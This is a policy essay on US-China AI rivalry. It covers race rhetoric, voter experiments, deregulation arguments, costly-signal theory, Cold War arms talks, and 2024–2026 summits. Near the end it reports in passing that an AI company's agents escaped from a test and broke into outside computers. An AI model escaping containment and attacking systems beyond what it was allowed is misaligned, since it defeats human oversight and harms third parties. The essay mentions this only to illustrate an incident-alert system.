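Leaders' words can also affect who wins arguments inside the other country. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its plan for "global dominance" in July 2025. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one of the meetings said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were pushing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but the mechanism is plausible. A Chinese official who wants fewer rules can quote American slogans without believing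 that America is racing, so the mechanism would work even on a government that doesn't take those slogans seriously.

### Voters and regulators

Some politicians may use the race frame because they think voters respond to it. The best-known experiment suggests that the frame has little effect on them. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three versions of a short news article. In the first, a security official wanted America to stay ahead. In the second, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. In the third, Stephen Hawking appealed to the common good of humanity.

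People who read the nationalist article showed no clear difference from those who read nothing in their support for investing more in military AI or for cooperating with China. Hawking's appeal had no measurable effect either. Musk's warning lowered support for military investment but did not clearly raise support for cooperation. Many people wanted both investment and cooperation and saw no conflict between them.

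The control group also read about an arms race, so the experiment cannot show what happens when people hear of a race for the first time. It compares different messages given to people who have already read about one. Another limitation is that most Americans in 2018 had thought about AI much less than they have now.

The word "race" may be fairly mild. Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Paul Thibodeau (2017), in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) against Climate Change*, found that people who read about a "war" on climate change felt more urgency and were more willing to change their behaviour than people who read about a "race". Climate change has no foreign enemy, so the result may not carry over to AI, but Alexandr Wang may have chosen the word "war" for this effect when he paid for an advertisement about an "AI War".

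The frame could still influence legislators, who hear from lobbyists more often than from pollsters. Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules because they think speed will make them more secure. If every government reasons this way, they all end up with the same dangerous technology and fewer protections.

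Unlike most critics, Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, and asks whether deregulation would help anyone win it. He thinks it would help only if a lead in AI lasts, if rules slow developers down a lot, and if the extra speed is worth more to national security than the safety it replaces. He rejects all three. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. On the second, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, as environmental standards helped create electric carmakers such as Tesla and BYD.

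Abiri's case is uneven. The test scores he relies on can hide a real lag, which Epoch AI puts at about seven months. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules. Emissions limits give a carmaker a reason to invent a better engine, but it is less obvious what a three-month wait for a safety test would lead an AI developer to invent. His third point is stronger. A model that helps terrorists build a biological weapon is dangerous even to the country that developed it first.

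An appeal to the race with China can fail, at least when state governments, child-safety groups and musicians all oppose the measure it is meant to support. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and Lawfare quotes advertisements for it that warned, "we can't let China get the upper hand." The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

### How a rival can become less frightened

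Merton thought people could break self-fulfilling prophecies. Around the crash of 1929, bank runs destroyed more than 2,000 American banks a year. He noted that the average fell to 28 after the government began to insure deposits. Depositors no longer lost anything by leaving their money in the bank, so a rumour gave them no reason to withdraw it.

No one can insure a country against its rival's superintelligence, so governments have to rely on convincing one another that they can be trusted. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that this takes a costly signal.

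Suppose that each army division a government disbands costs it 1 if it only wants to defend itself and 4 if it plans to attack, because the attacker has more use for soldiers. Either kind of government gains 8 if its rival trusts it. Both kinds will promise peace, since a promise is free. Both will disband one division, because even the attacker pays 4 to gain 8. But an attacker won't disband three divisions, which would cost it 12, while a defender will disband as many as seven and still come out ahead. A cut of between three and seven divisions therefore convinces the rival, and a smaller one doesn't. (The numbers are invented.)

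This explains why small gestures often disappoint the people who make them, and why governments discount promises of restraint from a country that is behind. A country gives up nothing by promising not to abuse a lead it doesn't have, and it may change its mind once it has one. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic weapons, the Soviet Union proposed that all countries destroy theirs within three months. American officials were unimpressed and wanted inspections first.

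China's talk of AI as a public good has the same weakness, as does Putin's recent view that nobody can monopolise AI. Both countries' leaders may be sincere, but they would say the same thing in 2026 if they secretly planned to dominate the world with AI. A country that is behind could make a more convincing offer by accepting limits that would still bind it if it caught up, such as permanent foreign inspection of its largest data centres.

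The side that is ahead has plenty to give up, so its gestures can be informative, but it may lose its lead if it misjudges its rival. The sale of H200s is a poor signal of goodwill because both Washington and Nvidia made money on it.

Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on how to keep AI under control, as the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They argue that no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, and that sharing would also signal cooperative intentions. The first argument is good, but it undermines the second. A government bent on domination would also want its rival's AI to stay under control, so it would share the research too. Sharing would make everyone safer, but by Kydd's standard it would reveal little about a government's intentions. It would reveal more if the research also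 helped the rival build better models, because a government that was racing would then want to keep the research secret.

Kydd's work challenges the view that talk causes rivalries. In his models, two governments that only want security can usually find a gesture large enough to convince each other of this, so a rivalry that persists is some evidence that at least one side wants more than security. This inference is weaker for AI, because a government can watch its rival destroy a missile but cannot easily check that it has given up an AI model.

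### Geneva, 1985

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also said that they would not seek military superiority. That promise is more relevant to AI, because superiority is what the winner of a race is supposed to gain.

The words alone changed little. Reagan continued his missile defence programme, which Gorbachev saw as an attempt to gain superiority, and their next meeting collapsed over it in October 1986. Gorbachev had already paused Soviet nuclear tests, but many in Washington dismissed this as propaganda because the Soviet Union had just completed a series of them.

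Later Soviet actions convinced most American sceptics. Under a treaty signed in December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each let the other's inspectors watch. A year later Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. In 1989 he let the communist governments there fall. Kydd treats these steps as costly signals, because a Soviet leader who still hoped to dominate Europe would not have taken them.

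Other scholars put more weight on the failing Soviet economy, which made a large army hard to afford. If they are right, the concessions were a smaller sacrifice than they seemed, and the rivalry ended largely for material reasons, which some people think is also how it began. But economic trouble doesn't explain everything, since Gorbachev could have cut the army quietly and kept the inspectors out.

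In January 2022, the five main nuclear powers jointly repeated the 1985 Geneva statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and Putin hinted at using nuclear weapons against anyone who intervened.

### Lima, 2024

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently. The United States had already made the nuclear commitment on its own, but China had not publicly joined an American president in making it before.

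This promise was easy to make, as there is little reason to think that either leader wanted to let a computer start a nuclear war. It is also hard to verify, because satellite images can't show whether an officer or a program makes a decision. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep it, and point to the Soviet "dead hand" system, which was designed to retaliate even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. A weaker state that fears a disarming strike has the most reason to want such a system.

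The statement had no visible effect on the competition in chips. On 2 December the Biden administration announced new controls on 140 more companies. The next day, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

### Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in September 2026 to start a regular dialogue on AI and to create a system for alerting each other to serious incidents. Washington calls it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", while China, in a statement reported by the *Express Tribune*, called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

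Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already leading preparations for talks that spring, described what the dialogue would cover on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned that nobody should have illusions about their differences. Bessent pursued the dialogue even though he had written earlier in the year that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

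Bessent's description includes no limits on what either country may build. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. On 19 November, in Shenzhen for a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Republic World's *'Looking Forward to Historic Trilateral'*.

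Later that day Trump met Xi and Putin together for 90 minutes, the first meeting of its kind, according to *Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines* (DeCamp, 2026). The three issued a joint declaration, and *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the summit ended with calls for fewer nuclear weapons and world peace. Xi repeated the Geneva sentence about nuclear war. Analysts told the newspaper that the summit was unlikely to settle the large disputes over Ukraine, trade or AI.

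The competition continued much as before. In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' rental of American chips, and on 4 December Trump repeated that whoever won the race for superintelligence would win. He and Xi were due to meet again that month in Miami.

By Kydd's standard, these meetings revealed little about either government's intentions. A government gives up almost nothing by agreeing to set up an alert system, but it would give up more by using it. Suppose that an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into computers abroad, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face. Telling Beijing at once would embarrass the company, reveal something about how its models fail, and perhaps give Chinese officials a reason to demand limits. An American government that called anyway would be accepting harms that a government set on winning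 above all else would rather avoid.

Earlier hotlines between the two countries have a discouraging record. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, the American defence secretary tried to phone his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call.
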